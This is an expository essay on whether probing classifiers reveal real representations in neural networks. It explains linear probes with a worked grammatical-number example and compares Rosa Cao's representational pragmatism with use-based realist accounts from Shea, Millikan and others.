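# Do Probing Classifiers Reveal Real Representations? Rosa Cao's Representational Pragmatism and Its Rivals

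## What a probe measures and what "representation" can mean

A probing classifier, or probe, is a small model that researchers train to predict some property of an input from the internal activity of a neural network. For example, after a network processes a sentence, a probe might predict whether its subject is singular or plural. When the predictions are good, researchers often say that the network "represents" the property, but whether this claim is justified is disputed. Rosa Cao, a philosopher at Stanford, holds that representations are relative to a probe. Some of her rivals hold that what a network represents is determined by its own workings, others that talk of representation is just a convenient way to describe the network, and still others that the concept is confused.

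In *Probing Classifiers* (2021), Belinkov traces the method to about 2015, when Köhn and, separately, Gupta and colleagues trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. Alain and Bengio proposed the same idea for image models in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016).

### From a sentence to activation vectors

A language model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each token. It then passes these lists through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has an attention step, which mixes some information from other tokens' lists into each token's list. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, give the example "We were sitting on the river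 bank". When the model updates the list for "bank", attention puts a high weight on "river", so the numbers for "bank" differ from what they would be in a sentence about money. Another step in the layer transforms each list separately. After the last layer, the model converts the result into probabilities for what a word will be.

An activation vector, written h(s) for an input s, is the list of numbers a model computes at one layer and one token position. BERT, an early and much-studied language model, has 12 layers and 768 numbers in each vector, so a sentence of ten tokens produces 120 vectors containing about 92,000 numbers in total.

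Nobody can find the grammar in these vectors by looking, partly because a single entry need not mean anything. Solinsky and Pakhomov imagine a system that encodes "noun" as (1, 0, 0), "singular" as (0, 1, 0) and "animal" as (0, 0, 1). If the system contains only linear steps, an engineer could rewrite it so that "noun" becomes (0.5, −3, 2), with the other two changed to match, without changing its outward behaviour. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, which tie meanings to individual units to some extent, but not completely. One unit in an image classifier responded strongly to both lipstick and wild boars. Recovering a property spread over many entries requires the right weighted combination of them, and training a probe is a way to search for it.

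### Building a probe

The researcher chooses a property, a layer and a token position, and collects sentences whose labels are already known. She runs each sentence through the network and stores the activation vector next to the label. The network itself stays frozen, meaning that nothing in the training of the probe alters its weights. The simplest and commonest choice is a linear probe:

p(label | h) = softmax(Wh + b)

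Here h is the activation vector, W has one row of weights for each label, and b has one number for each label. Multiplying W by h and adding b gives a score z for each label. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

Training adjusts W and b to reduce the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log p over the training examples, where p is the probability the probe gives to the correct label. Alain and Bengio note that this is a convex problem for a linear probe, so training can't get stuck in a poor local optimum. Finally, the researcher freezes the probe too and scores it on sentences held out of training.

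The recipe has hardly changed. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the same formula in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, also follow it, except that they first subtract the average activation.

### A worked example

Suppose activation vectors had only two entries, h₁ and h₂, and the subject nouns of four training sentences produced the invented values below.

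| Sentence | Label | h(s) | h₁ − h₂ | Probability of "plural" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The boy goes to the movies | singular | (1, 2) | −1 | 0.27 |
| The key is on the table | singular | (3, 5) | −2 | 0.12 |
| The boys go to the movies | plural | (2, 0) | 2 | 0.88 |
| The keys are on the table | plural | (5, 3) | 2 | 0.88 |

The difference between the two entries separates the plural sentences from the singular ones, but neither entry does so alone. In order of size, the first entries are 1, 2, 3 and 5, and the labels alternate along that order, as they do for the second entries. If "plural" has the weights (1, −1), "singular" has the weights (0, 0), and b is zero, then the score for "plural" is h₁ − h₂, the score for "singular" is always 0, and softmax yields the probabilities in the last column. For "The boys go to the movies", the probability of "plural" is e² / (e² + 1) = 0.88. The cross-entropy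 with these weights is 0.17, compared with 0.69 if all weights were zero and the probe gave each label a probability of one half.

With two labels, only the difference between the scores matters, so a single weight vector is enough. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) trained this kind of probe on BERT in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, using 768 weights instead of the toy example's two.

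We can now test the probe on three held-out sentences. "The dog barks" gives (2, 4), so its score is −2 and the probe correctly predicts singular. "The dogs near the tree bark" gives (4, 1), so its score is 3 and the probe correctly predicts plural with a probability of 0.95. "Those sheep are grazing" gives (3, 4), so its score is −1 and the probe wrongly predicts singular.

The last case matters more than one would guess from an accuracy of two in three, because every plural subject in the training set ended in -s and no singular one did. Training would have produced the same weights if the researcher had named her labels "ends in -s" and "does not end in -s". If she had tested only on regular nouns, the probe would have scored perfectly, and she would have reported a finding about grammatical number.

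### What a good score licenses

A high held-out score shows that a weighted sum of the activations at that layer and position can recover the label on inputs like those in the test. This can be informative. For example, Lasri and colleagues replaced the verb in a sentence with a mask token, a placeholder that is the same for every missing word. At the input layer, the vector at that position held no information about whether the verb should be singular or plural. By the middle layers, a linear probe could remove nearly all the uncertainty, so the information must have come from the rest of the sentence.

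Probes can also fail. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) covers 25 models and 67 sets of test sentences. Probes succeeded on anywhere from 13.4% of the sets for Pythia-14m, a tiny model, to 94.0% for Qwen3-14B. On the sets where they failed, their accuracy was around 50%.

Low probe accuracy doesn't show that a layer lacks the information. The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, implies that a later layer can't hold more information about the input than the layer it was computed from. Yet when Alain and Bengio put linear probes on ResNet-50, an image classifier, the error rate on held-out images fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block they probed. The input pixels held all the information about the image that the later layers had, but a linear probe could get almost nothing out of them.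 Such a probe measures how conveniently the information is laid out for a weighted sum. Barez and colleagues list "the property is not encoded" among the conclusions that researchers should not draw from low accuracy.

A good score also leaves other possibilities open. A more powerful probe might compute the property itself from whatever it receives. The signal might belong to a correlate, as with the -s endings. And the network might never use the information. Solinsky and Pakhomov found that in Pythia-70m, another small language model, only some of the features that mark plural nouns affect the verb when altered. Wang and colleagues followed twelve properties through the training of two Pythia models. Probe scores mostly climbed and stayed up. For several properties, though, the model's training loss became more sensitive along the directions the probe had found, then less so. The probe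 scores for those properties therefore didn't simply track how much the directions mattered to prediction at the time.

### Vehicle and content

Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation from its content, which helps with the -s problem. The vehicle is the state that does the representing, such as a pattern of activations, and the content is what that state represents, such as "the subject is plural". Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, note that interpretability researchers use the word "feature" for both, sometimes meaning a direction in the space of activations and sometimes a property of the input, like positive sentiment or the Golden Gate Bridge. Separating them gives two lines of research, one into which contents a model represents and the other into which of its states carry them.

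In the toy example, the candidate vehicle is an activation vector's position along the direction (1, −1), which was found by training the probe. The candidate content came from the researcher, who labeled the sentences "singular" or "plural" before training, so the labels might misdescribe what the direction carries. A probe score doesn't explain what makes a state represent cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things, which is what philosophers want from a theory of content.

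Williams and colleagues also note that machine learning researchers often use "representation" for any intermediate pattern of activations, while philosophers use it for an internal component whose function is to encode information about something external and so to drive appropriate behaviour. In the first sense, every activation vector is a representation, whether or not it has anything to do with grammar.

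### Three levels of representation

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest attempt to sort out these usages. Cao is one of its seven co-authors, who come from philosophy, neuroscience and computer science. The paper groups existing definitions into three levels rather than picking one.

At Level 1, a representation is any internal state that carries information about something. Any non-constant function of the data counts, and a person's heart rate represents how excited they are. This definition is easy to test and common in machine learning, but it doesn't allow for misrepresentation. Someone who puts on prism glasses will reach to the wrong side of a cup, though their visual system carries as much information about the cup's location as before. Level 1 also doesn't single out one thing that a state represents. A cell in the visual cortex that responds to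 edges also correlates with object boundaries and bits of texture, so by this definition it represents all of them.

Level 2 adds a requirement of potential use. The information must bear on some goal of the system and be in a format the system could feasibly act on. The signal leaving the retina contains the identity of the object in view, but extracting it takes a great deal of further processing. Baker and colleagues treat linear decoding as a paradigm of Level 2 analysis, so an ordinary probe result belongs at this level. Level 2 also allows for misrepresentation. If the job of a brain region is to detect faces, its response to an electrical outlet misrepresents the outlet. But the verdict now depends on what the investigator assumes about the system's goals and about which decoders are fair. An encrypted file, for example, is in a usable format for anyone who holds the key. Level 2 analysis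 cannot settle disputes over those assumptions.

Level 3 requires that the system actually use the state. Many neurons carry information about the direction in which dots on a screen are moving, but on this view only those that affect the animal's judgement represent it. Researchers usually test this by changing the state and seeing whether behaviour changes to match. Even this test may not settle what the state represents. Biologists have known for decades which part of a frog's brain responds to small dark moving spots and triggers prey-catching, but they still debate whether its content is closer to "frog food" or to "small moving object". Level 3 also excludes states that the system will use only later, such as a phrase that someone has memorised in a language they have yet to learn.

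In the sheep sentence, the vector for "sheep" involves no error at Level 1, because the direction correlates with both plurality and final -s. At Level 2, the vector misrepresents the subject's number if the relevant task is choosing the verb. At Level 3, one would have to find out whether the vector causes the network to favour "is" over "are".

The 2026 article denies that later levels are more correct than earlier ones, or that they always nest inside them. For example, an imagined route through a maze can be a Level 2 representation even though it carries no information about the present state of the world. An earlier version, the conference poster abstract *Use and Usability* (Lange, Baker and colleagues, 2024), came close to presenting the levels as a hierarchy, describing each one as adding assumptions and restrictions.

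Baker and colleagues showed the poster at the 2024 conference on Cognitive Computational Neuroscience (CCN) and polled visitors. After hearing the levels explained, each visitor put a sticker on a grid to show the level at which they think about representations and the level at which they publish. The answers varied, and nobody claimed to publish at a higher level than they think. Baker and colleagues take this as a sign that the levels are meaningful, but they call the poll informal and preliminary. The evidence is weak because the few respondents were all visitors to one poster and rated themselves in terms they had just learned. The gap between thinking and publishing might only reflect how much harder causal evidence is to get. Still, people at a single meeting evidently meant different things by "representation".

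Baker and colleagues allow the user of a representation to be another part of the system, the system as a whole, or somebody outside it. An engineer, for example, can use the electrical rhythms of a person's brain as a password, whatever those rhythms do for the brain. A probe is also an outside user, with weights fitted to the researcher's labels. In Belinkov's formal account, its score depends on the network, the data used to train the network, the probe, and the data used to train the probe. This leaves open whether what a probe finds is a fact about the network, the probe, or the two together.

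## Cao's view: representations are relative to a probe

In *Putting Representations to Use* (2022), Rosa Cao argues that, roughly, something in a brain or a network counts as a representation if people can pick it out, recognise it when it recurs, and manipulate it to get the effects they would expect of a representation. She calls this position representational pragmatism. Picking something out requires an instrument or procedure, which she calls a probe, so something is a candidate representation only relative to some probe.

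### Why use the word at all?

Neuroscientists and AI researchers both call patterns of internal activity "representations", and Cao asks what justifies the term. We can describe this physical activity without it. In *What are representations for?*, slides for a workshop in Dublin, Cao (2022) quotes the neuroscientist Florian Engert, who reduces the problem to translating one set of spikes (the electrical pulses of neurons) into another. Someone could likewise describe a language model as arithmetic that turns one list of numbers into the next.

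In the slides, Cao suggests two reasons for keeping the word "representation". It might connect two levels of explanation, so that facts about wiring help explain behaviour. Or it might be shorthand for combinations of physical states that are too complicated to spell out. She also wonders whether the term now has too many meanings to be useful.

In *What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term 'representation'?* (Middlebrooks, 2025), a podcast discussion that included Cao, the philosopher Frances Egan used the example of a frog and a fly to illustrate a point from Cao's 2022 paper. The fly, the light reaching the frog's eye and many events in the frog's brain are all part of one long causal chain. Saying that a particular state represents a bug highlights the part of that chain that matters for explaining how the frog catches prey.

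Cao also wants the concept of representation to guide research. She thinks an ideal account would let a researcher who starts from a mechanism say what representational role it plays and with what content. It would also let a researcher who starts from a model of behaviour that posits such a role look for the mechanism.

The word "representation" can change its meaning within a single page. As an exercise, Cao shows her audience a passage about vision, in which roughly 100 million photoreceptors deliver a pixelated description of a scene and later stages turn it into more sophisticated representations. She then labels different parts of the passage with different notions of representation, offering two possible notions for one part. The table lists her four notions, but the examples in the last column are not hers.

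| Notion | Who uses it | Part in explanation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person's thoughts and experiences, open to introspection | Everyone | What neuroscience has to explain, and perhaps an explanation of behaviour | A reader's thought that several dogs are barking |
| A pattern of activity that varies with something of interest | Neuroscientists | A name for complex physical events | Activations that differ between singular and plural subjects |
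| Anything with a certain functional role, such as carrying information for a user | Philosophers and psychologists | A possible bridge between mechanism and psychology | A state that a network uses to choose between "is" and "are" |
| A scheme that maps a range of contents onto a range of physical states | Computational researchers | An abstract mapping that is systematic in a useful way | The rule that a higher h₁ − h₂ means "more likely plural" |

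An ordinary probe finds a pattern of activity that varies with a property. People who report the result often mean something stronger, that the pattern has a functional role. One can read Cao's conditions as an account of what it takes to get from the first claim to the second. She doesn't think being useful is enough to make something a representation, since she writes on one of her slides that some useful biological processes involve no representations.

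Cao worries most about people moving from claims about activity or function to claims about thoughts and experiences. On Middlebrooks's podcast, the neuroscientist John Krakauer of Johns Hopkins University wanted his colleagues to stop using "representation" for information in neurons. Cao agreed with almost everything in his diagnosis but opposed the ban. She would let people who come to neuroscience from different fields keep using the word in different ways, provided that nobody equivocates between neural and mental representation and then claims an explanation that doesn't exist yet. She gave the example of philosophers who read about neural representations and conclude that science has vindicated cognitive or first-person ones. By her standard, decoding "plural" from BERT with a probe is not a reason to credit BERT with thoughts about plurals.

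### Identifying a candidate

Cao first asks for some probe that lets us identify a causally effective state and identify it again later. Many kinds of probe would presumably qualify, including an electrode, a brain scanner combined with a decoder, and a linear probe on activation vectors.

Identifying the state again matters because a state that occurred only once couldn't explain much. Someone who says that a brain region represents faces expects the same kind of state to occur with the next face. The earlier toy probe, with weights (1, −1), picks out every activation vector whose first entry is larger than its second. It picks out the vector for "boys" in training and later the vector for "dogs".

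This gets harder with more than one instrument. Mace's *Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience* discusses engrams, the physical traces of memories, which neuroscientists try to find with different detection methods. To know whether two methods have found the same engram, they would have to know exactly what they are trying to find again, and in some cases nothing settles that. Cao's view partly reduces this problem, since each method can have its own candidate. But anyone who wants to combine the results of two laboratories must still ask whether their candidates match.

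The demand for identification is far too easy to meet on its own. The toy example had seven sentences, and there are 2⁷ = 128 ways to sort seven activation vectors into two labelled groups. For each way, some probe gets all seven right, even if it's only a lookup table. Suppose a researcher groups "The boy goes to the movies" with "The keys are on the table", and "The key is on the table" with "The boys go to the movies". Her lookup table will sort these sentences correctly every time, but it's hard to believe that the network represents a property that one boy shares with several keys. A candidate like this is gerrymandered, meaning that only the investigator's choice of probe unites the members of the group.

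Cao does require the state to be causally effective, but this excludes very little in a neural network. Each layer computes its activations from those of earlier layers, so almost any change to an activation vector changes something later in the network. The boy-or-keys states also have effects, so they meet the requirement.

### Manipulating the candidate

Cao therefore also asks the researcher to intervene by deliberately changing the candidate state. The effects must fit the functional role the researcher has assigned to that state. She describes this requirement as a kind of constraint against gerrymandering.

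Suppose the later layers of the toy network favour a plural verb whenever h₁ − h₂ is above zero. "The dog" gives the vector (2, 4), with a difference of −2, so the network continues with "barks". While the network is running, the researcher adds (2, −2) to this vector. It becomes (4, 2), the difference rises to 2, and the network writes "bark", although the input still mentions only one dog. We would expect this result if the difference represented the number of the subject. If the network had still written "barks", or had produced gibberish, the difference would have failed as a candidate representation.

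The boy-or-keys group does fail. Replacing the vector for "The boy", (1, 2), with the vector for "The key", (3, 5), takes the network out of the group, and the verb stays singular. Replacing it with the vector for "The boys", (2, 0), also takes the network out of the group, but the verb becomes plural. Leaving the group therefore has no consistent effect on the verb. Someone could still propose another role for the group, but they would have to show effects that fit that role.

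Baker and colleagues, Cao among them, describe several cases from neuroscience that also involve both identification and manipulation. On one hypothesis they cite, a linear decoder can classify scans of the fusiform face area, a region of the human brain, by whether the person is looking at a face, though not by whose face it is. This would count as identification. The evidence from manipulation is that electrical stimulation of the region makes people see something face-like, and damage to it impairs face recognition while sparing other visual abilities. Similarly, in the moving-dots task, stimulating a brain region called MT influences which way a monkey judges the dots to be moving.

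The effect has to depend on the content of the representation. Baker and colleagues point out that a stroke might change how a frog hunts, but not because of what the affected tissue represented. If a scientist stimulated the right neurons and the frog hallucinated a worm, the effect would depend on the content. Cao made much the same point on Middlebrooks's podcast. Krakauer, who is also a stroke neurologist, said that he knows exactly where a lesion will take away a patient's language, and that this tells him very little about how language works. Cao replied that this knowledge helps to explain strokes, but that to explain language one would want more fine-grained manipulations that change particular things.

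Fine-grained manipulations are much easier in a language model than in a brain. Mace notes that interventions in the brain modify several variables at once, and that researchers can't hold the rest of the brain constant while they intervene. In a network, they can read and change any number. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* (2023) describes edits to a model's internal states that made it treat a noun as a verb. In another example, researchers changed a model's encoding of Pierre Curie's field to medicine, and its predictions about his professional accomplishments changed to match. The edit affected inferences that nobody had edited directly, which is better evidence that the encoding has a role in the model's processing than a single changed word would be.

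Even a successful manipulation might not settle what the state represents. If editing the state changes the verb from "barks" to "bark", that fits the idea that the state represents plurality, but it fits equally well if the state represents a final -s on the noun and the network uses that to choose its verbs. To tell which, the researcher needs a test that would come out differently in the two cases. She could ask the model to spell the noun after the edit. If the state represents a final -s, the spelling should change.

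### When the probe is itself a trained classifier

Cao's two conditions, as she states them, don't exclude trained probes. Unlike an electrode, a trained probe raises the worry that it has learned to compute the property itself. Her conditions suggest a reply, though she doesn't make the argument herself.

The probe f assigns a label f(h) to an activation vector h, so identification depends on f. To manipulate the candidate, the researcher replaces h with a different vector h′ and observes the output g(h′), where g is the part of the network after the probed layer. The probe plays no part in computing g(h′), so what it has learned can't make g output "bark" instead of "barks".

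This is a good reply, but the researcher used the weights of f to choose h′, so her edit still depends on the probe. If she tries many probes and many edits, she may also find one that has the right effect by chance. Interventions may also mislead in ways that probes don't.

One could instead restrict which probes count from the start. According to Baker and colleagues, researchers who decode brain activity often use only decoders that the brain could implement, since they want to know how the brain itself might interpret a signal. Cao's requirement of "some probe" has no such restriction, so only the manipulation can rule out spurious representations. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for when a component of a language model represents a property, and uses probing classifiers to apply them.

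### Different questions, different representations

To apply Cao's two conditions, a researcher has to choose a probe and say what a representation ought to do in the case at hand. Researchers who choose differently may find different representations in the same system, and Cao accepts this as a kind of pluralism.

Baker and colleagues give the example of a baby in distress. For the baby, this state may simply represent the baby's own condition. Within the system of baby and parent, the same state leads to crying and represents a need for someone to step in. The two descriptions are compatible.

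Purposes also affect how much evidence is enough. An engineer who wants to move a robotic arm with brain signals needs activity that a decoder can read, and it might even be ideal if that activity doesn't drive any muscles. But even someone with a purely practical interest in decoding may have to care about what the brain does with a signal. Baker and colleagues cite research on macaques suggesting that the usable patterns are largely limited to those that are already well established, presumably because they already have significant effects downstream.

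Pluralism about representation can rest on the variety inside a model, without appeal to the investigator's purposes. As Sprevak and Fallon summarise his paper in *Intro to the Symposium*, Fintan Mallory holds that we shouldn't identify the vehicles in large language models with any one kind of component, such as single neurons, patterns of activation or regions of activation space, and that the representations can have more than one format. Cao's pluralism also depends on who is asking and why.

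On Cao's view, researchers can still be wrong about what a network represents. Once they agree on a probe, a role and an intervention, whether the candidate representation passes depends on the network.

Cao sometimes limits what counts as a representation. She told Middlebrooks that in all the uses of "representation" she and her collaborators had collected, representations have to be used and usable. This is stricter than the taxonomy they later published, where at Level 1 a state only has to carry information. She added that it makes sense to talk about representation only within a larger system that does "representation-hungry" things, meaning things that involve what is absent, imaginary or very abstract. By that standard, a heart rate that happens to track excitement would probably not count.

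### What "relative to a probe" could mean

A second linear probe for the toy network, with weights (3, −4) instead of (1, −1), gives the same label as the original probe on all seven sentences, including the wrong one for "sheep". But the two probes disagree on the activation vector (7, 6). The original gives a score of 7 − 6 = 1 and predicts plural, while the new one gives a score of 21 − 24 = −3 and predicts singular. What this disagreement means depends on how one understands Cao's view that representations are relative to a probe.

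Perhaps only the evidence is relative to a probe, and the network represents number in some definite way. Probes would then detect that representation more or less accurately, as thermometers measure temperature, and one of the two probes would be wrong at (7, 6).

Or perhaps which states count as the same vehicle is relative to the probe. The activations and their effects exist whether or not anyone looks, but they aren't already grouped into vehicles. The two probes group them differently, so each has its own candidate vehicle.

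The most radical option is that a representation exists only relative to a probe. The network would then have no representation of number until somebody probes it, and perhaps none after they stop.

Cao's wording is hard to reconcile with the thermometer picture. For her, a state's being a representation "just is" a matter of our ability to pick it out, recognise it again and manipulate it. This is a claim about what being a representation consists in, and nobody would say that having a temperature consists in our ability to read it off a thermometer.

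Her wording doesn't fit much better with the idea that a representation's existence is relative to a probe. In her account, a probe picks out a state that is already causally effective, so the probe doesn't create it. She also writes only that we "can" identify the state, so a state could presumably meet her conditions in a network that nobody has examined yet.

Cao's exchange with Krakauer on Middlebrooks's podcast also suggests that she doesn't think measuring a representation creates it. Krakauer claimed that a closed computer contains no Word document, just information that the machine can turn into one. Cao totally disagreed, and told him that he made it sound as though things don't exist unless you're looking at them. In her view, a stored file or memory is still a representation, though not a current one, as long as the system has a well-established way of retrieving it. This is only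 indirect evidence, because they were talking about files and memories, not probes.

Cao is best read as individuating representations relative to a probe. She calls what a probe gives us a candidate "representation-relative-to-that-probe", and on this reading manipulation can show that some candidates fit a role better than others. The later layers of the toy network favour a plural verb at (7, 6), because the difference there is 1. A researcher who set the vector to those values would find that the candidate with weights (1, −1) predicts the verb and the one with weights (3, −4) doesn't. The researcher might never notice this with a cruder test, such as adding half of (3, −4) to the vector for "The dog". That gives (3.5, 2), which also makes the verb plural, so both candidates would pass. If two candidates passed every test anyone had a reason to run, it seems that Cao would see no further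 question about which was the real representation.

Baker and colleagues come close to this position. They find so many legitimate notions of representation in neuroscience that they see little point in asking which one *really* is representation. One can still ask whether the brain really has the structure that a given theory attributes to it. This allows for facts about the system that don't depend on the investigator, and someone who believes in relative existence would have trouble accepting such facts. The article has seven authors, though, so it isn't conclusive evidence of what Cao meant in 2022.

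Cao has made a comparable argument about consciousness. Warren and Cao (2023), in *Neural decoding, the Atlantis machine, and zombies*, start from studies that use patterns of brain activity to discover what people are experiencing. They imagine a super-decoder, the Atlantis machine, and argue that on plausible assumptions someone could build one someday. They conclude that philosophers should give up "robust" notions of consciousness, which lead to puzzles such as whether there could be zombies, beings physically just like us but without experience. They argue that more modest concepts can account for everything that needs explaining.

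It doesn't follow that representation is nothing more than what probes and interventions reveal. But the two arguments are similar, since both give reasons to doubt a further fact that explains nothing. The Atlantis machine also needn't conflict with Cao's warning about neural and mental representation, since we could use a machine to detect that someone is seeing a face without learning how a brain sees anything.

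The individuation reading has an awkward consequence. If what makes a state a representation is partly what people can do with it, then whether a network represents grammatical number depends partly on people, even though the network would produce the same verbs if nobody probed it. Realists object that Cao has confused the evidence that a state is a representation with what makes it one.

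## The realist view: the system's own use decides

Realists think that what a state represents depends on how the system itself uses it. Suppose a language model chooses the right verb forms partly because one of its internal states carries the grammatical number of the subject. The model does this whether or not anyone has trained a probe on it, so realists conclude that the state represented number before anyone looked. On this view, a probe is an instrument that can be right or wrong about how the system uses the state.

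Some neuroscientists define representation in this way. For Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019), a pattern of neural activity represents information about the world if its function is to convey that information to downstream regions, which use it to produce successful behaviour. The definition doesn't mention an experimenter, but it leaves open what gives a pattern a function.

### Shea's account

In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), the philosopher Nicholas Shea starts with what a system does and then asks what its internal states represent.

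An outcome is one of a system's "task functions" if it passes two tests. First, the system must produce it robustly, from a range of inputs and in a range of circumstances. One of Shea's examples is a squirrel that reaches a bird feeder under many different conditions. Second, some process must have stabilised the outcome. Natural selection may have favoured it, feedback during learning may have reinforced it, or it may have helped the organism to survive. Shea also accepts deliberate design. A marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl from any starting point, but reaching the bottom isn't one of its task functions, because no such process has stabilised that outcome.

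The system's internal states must also have some relation to the world that the system can exploit. The simpler of two such relations is correlation. A state R carries correlational information about a condition C if P(C | R) ≠ P(C), meaning that C is more or less likely given R than it is otherwise. The other relation is structural correspondence, as when distances on a map match distances between places.

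Most states correlate with many things. According to Shea, what a state represents depends only on the correlations that directly explain how the system performs its task functions.

In the toy network, the difference h₁ − h₂ correlates both with a plural subject and with a noun that ends in -s. Suppose training rewarded the network for predicting the verbs people actually wrote. Those verbs depend on the number of the subject, so the correlation with number directly explains why the network usually gets them right. The correlation with -s helps only because most plural nouns end in -s. Shea's account therefore supports "the subject is plural" as the content. For "Those sheep are grazing", the difference is −1, so the state misrepresents the subject as singular, and that misrepresentation explains why the network favours "is" over "are".

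Shea holds that correct representations explain a system's successes and incorrect ones explain its failures. One could describe every neuron that fires on the squirrel's way to the feeder, but that description would change with every route, while the same goal and sense of place explain all of them.

The appeal to history has the odd consequence that two networks with identical weights can differ in whether they represent anything. If a second network had exactly the same weights as the first by coincidence, without any training, it would produce the same verbs. But nothing would have stabilised its outputs, so on Shea's account its states would represent nothing, at least until it acquired a history of its own.

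Ruth Millikan's older theory, set out in *Biosemantics* (1989) and other works, also relies on history. She separates the mechanism that produces a sign from the one that consumes it, and argues that the consumer determines the content. A beaver slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers dive. Diving has helped beavers survive only when there was danger, so the slap means "danger", even if most slaps are false alarms. For the same reason, the state that triggers a frog's tongue represents food and not just a small dark thing, because only food benefited the frog's ancestors. In a neural network, many later components can read the same activations, so it may be hard to say which one is the consumer. Shea's account has the advantage of not needing to single one out.

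### The decoder's dictum

If use decides what a system represents, researchers may be able to decode information that the system doesn't represent. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, argue that neuroscientists often overlook this. They coin the term "decoder's dictum" for the principle that being able to decode information from patterns of neural activity is strong evidence about what the patterns represent. They find the principle in individual studies and in reviews by people who developed the decoding methods. Kriegeskorte and Kievit, for example, called a property "explicitly represented" if a linear combination of neural activities can read it out.

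Ritchie and colleagues reconstruct the reasoning behind the dictum before they reject it:

1. If a classifier can tell apart the patterns from two experimental conditions, the patterns contain information about the conditions.
2. If the brain uses those patterns as a code, there must be some way to decode them.
3. A representation is a state that carries information in a format the system can use.
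4. A linear classifier is a fair stand-in for the brain's own decoding, since a single neuron can also combine its inputs linearly.

It would follow that whatever a linear classifier can decode is in a format the brain can use. Ritchie and colleagues dispute this last step. They argue that a linear classifier may be biologically plausible and still be "greedy", meaning that it will exploit any difference between the conditions, whether or not the brain does.

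Their best evidence comes from regions that neuroscientists understand fairly well. In the primary visual cortex, V1, neurons that respond to lines of the same orientation sit together in columns. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity, is too coarse to resolve these columns. Yet linear classifiers can decode orientation from V1 scans very well. There are at least three competing explanations, each based on some incidental bias in the data, such as activity caused by the edges of the stimulus. So even where the brain represents a property, the classifier may be using other information to decode it.

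Anyone who assumed that the most decodable brain region is the one that represents motion would pick the wrong region. Most cells in V5/MT+ encode the direction of motion, while fewer than half of the neurons in V1 are sensitive to motion at all. But when Seymour and colleagues decoded visual motion in 2009, their classifier was 86% accurate on V1 and only 65% accurate on V5/MT+. Later work found a directional bias in the responses of V1 and its neighbours that is missing from V5/MT+, which appears to explain the result.

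Failure to decode information is also a poor guide to whether the brain represents it. Single-neuron recordings show that certain face-sensitive regions in macaques strongly represent whose face the animal is seeing, but Dubois and colleagues couldn't decode identity from fMRI scans of those regions. *Multivariate pattern analysis and the search for neural representations* also rejects the inference from decoding to representation and raises four conceptual challenges to it.

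Some of these problems are specific to brain scans. A researcher who probes a language model reads the same numbers that the later layers receive, and those layers also take weighted sums of them, so the fourth step is more plausible for a language model than for a brain. But the researcher fits the probe's weights to her own labels, while the later layers' weights are already fixed, so those layers may or may not use the direction she has found.

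### Which patterns track success?

Williams, Dang and Kanwisher (2007), in *Only some spatial patterns of fMRI response are read out*, looked for evidence that the brain uses a pattern of activity by comparing people's correct and incorrect answers. Participants judged the shapes of objects while in a scanner. If someone's answer depends on a pattern of activity, the pattern should carry more information about the shape when the answer is right than when it's wrong.

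The researchers compared correct and incorrect trials in the retinotopic cortex, where neighbouring patches of tissue respond to neighbouring parts of the visual field, and in the lateral occipital cortex (LOC), which helps people recognise objects. They could decode the shape category from both regions. In the LOC, however, they could do so only on correct trials, while the retinotopic cortex showed no such difference. They concluded that the brain reads out only some spatial patterns during the task.

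This result fits realism well, since a probe can decode the shape from two regions but only one seems to drive the person's answer. It doesn't show that the information in the retinotopic cortex is unused, though. Visual signals pass through early visual areas on their way to the LOC, so the brain probably uses that information to build the later pattern. The result also doesn't show misrepresentation in Shea's sense. Evidence for that would be an LOC pattern, on incorrect trials, for the shape the person wrongly reported, but the experiment found only that the pattern for the correct shape was missing.

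The comparison is also correlational. People may attend more closely on some trials, which could sharpen the pattern in the LOC and independently improve their answers. The contrast between early and late regions may not hold for other tasks either. *Neural Determinants of Task Performance during Feature-Based Attention in Human Cortex* (2018) found that patterns in occipital areas, at the back of the brain, varied with participants' performance when they attended to clockwise or counterclockwise motion.

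Ritchie and colleagues count the 2007 experiment as valuable evidence but don't think a link with behaviour is enough. Activity in V1 can predict whether someone is experiencing a visual illusion, although V1 mainly encodes simple features such as brightness and orientation. That activity may only influence later processing, which then determines what the person reports. They would prefer to use the structure of the activity, together with a psychological model, to predict behaviour in detail. For instance, Carlson and Ritchie found that people categorised an image faster when the activity pattern it produced lay further from a classifier's decision boundary, as a standard model of decision-making implies. Ritchie and colleagues think even this result only suggests a direction for further work.

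### Yetman on language models

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, applies a use-based account to language models. He holds that an internal state R of a system S represents a feature z if it meets four conditions:

- **Information:** R carries information about z.
- **Exploitability:** S can exploit this information.
- **Behavior:** exploiting it enables S to behave robustly in ways that relate to z.
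- **Role:** R plays a causal role in the mechanisms behind that behaviour.

Yetman argues that the conditions are jointly sufficient and takes no position on whether they are necessary. The conditions don't mention an investigator, and probes serve only to test the first two.

He measures information as mutual information, I(R, z) = H(z) − H(z | R), where the entropy H is the average surprise at learning a value. The first condition requires only that this be above zero. In the toy example, if the seven sentences are equally likely, the sign of h₁ − h₂ carries 0.52 bits about whether the subject is plural and 0.99 bits about whether the noun ends in -s. It carries more about the spelling because it always matches the spelling but gets the number of "sheep" wrong. The state therefore meets the first condition for both contents. Counting bits would favour the spelling, whereas Shea's account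 favours number.

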